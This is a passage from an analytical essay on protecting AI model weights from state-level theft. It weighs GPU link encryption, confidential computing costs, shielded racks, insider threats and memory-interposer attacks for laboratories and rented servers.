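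An implant also has to get its data out of the building. An isolated network and a limit on outgoing data make that hard, so a state might use a hidden radio transmitter. The draft therefore requires shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

### Does a laboratory need it in its own building?

Link encryption arguably doesn't protect weights from a state-level attacker. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves separate three roles: who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. A laboratory with its own data center both runs the chips and controls the data. It has no cloud administrator or other tenants to keep out, and its own guards watch the cables. The greatest threats to it are probably insiders and suppliers, and link encryption does little against them.

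Confidential mode is also expensive. Suppose a cluster costs $1 billion a year to run, and confidential mode cuts its throughput by 12 percent, as in one of Asad and Grunseid's tests on Blackwell. To do the same work, the laboratory would need 1 / 0.88 = 1.136 times as much computing, which would cost about $136 million more a year. That money could pay for many guards, background checks and inspections instead. NVLink encryption causes only a small part of the loss, but NVIDIA's documents describe it only as part of confidential mode.

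Physical security depends on guards and technicians, and a state can recruit them. On an unencrypted cluster, anyone who can handle a cable, a switch or a GPU board could give the state access to the weights. That includes repair contractors, and a cluster with thousands of GPUs needs constant repair. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to weights to a few tens of people. A large laboratory can't meet that limit if everyone who can touch the hardware counts as having access. Encrypting the links lets a laboratory have someone replace a switch tray without trusting them with the weights.

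Thiergart and colleagues side with the reply. They require encrypted links even though their accelerators sit in a guarded building where at least two fully vetted people must be present at all times. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough against a state. But their support for encryption is a judgement, because they don't estimate how much it adds once the other measures are in place.

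The reply is stronger when the laboratory runs its models on rented servers, as companies often do, because the people with physical access work for someone else and the laboratory can't choose or monitor them. A white paper Anthropic published on confidential inference includes model weights among the things such a system can protect.

The 2025 memory attacks weaken the reply in both settings, because a dishonest technician can attack the memory modules on current servers instead. The SL5 draft suggests a way to avoid this. If the weights stayed encrypted from storage until they were inside the GPU, and the GPU didn't rely on the processor to protect them, a memory interposer would record only ciphertext for which the processor had no key. A forged report from the processor would also be useless, because the key broker would release the model's key only to the GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs don't work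 this way yet, so for now a laboratory that encrypts its links should guard its memory modules as carefully as it would guard unencrypted cables.
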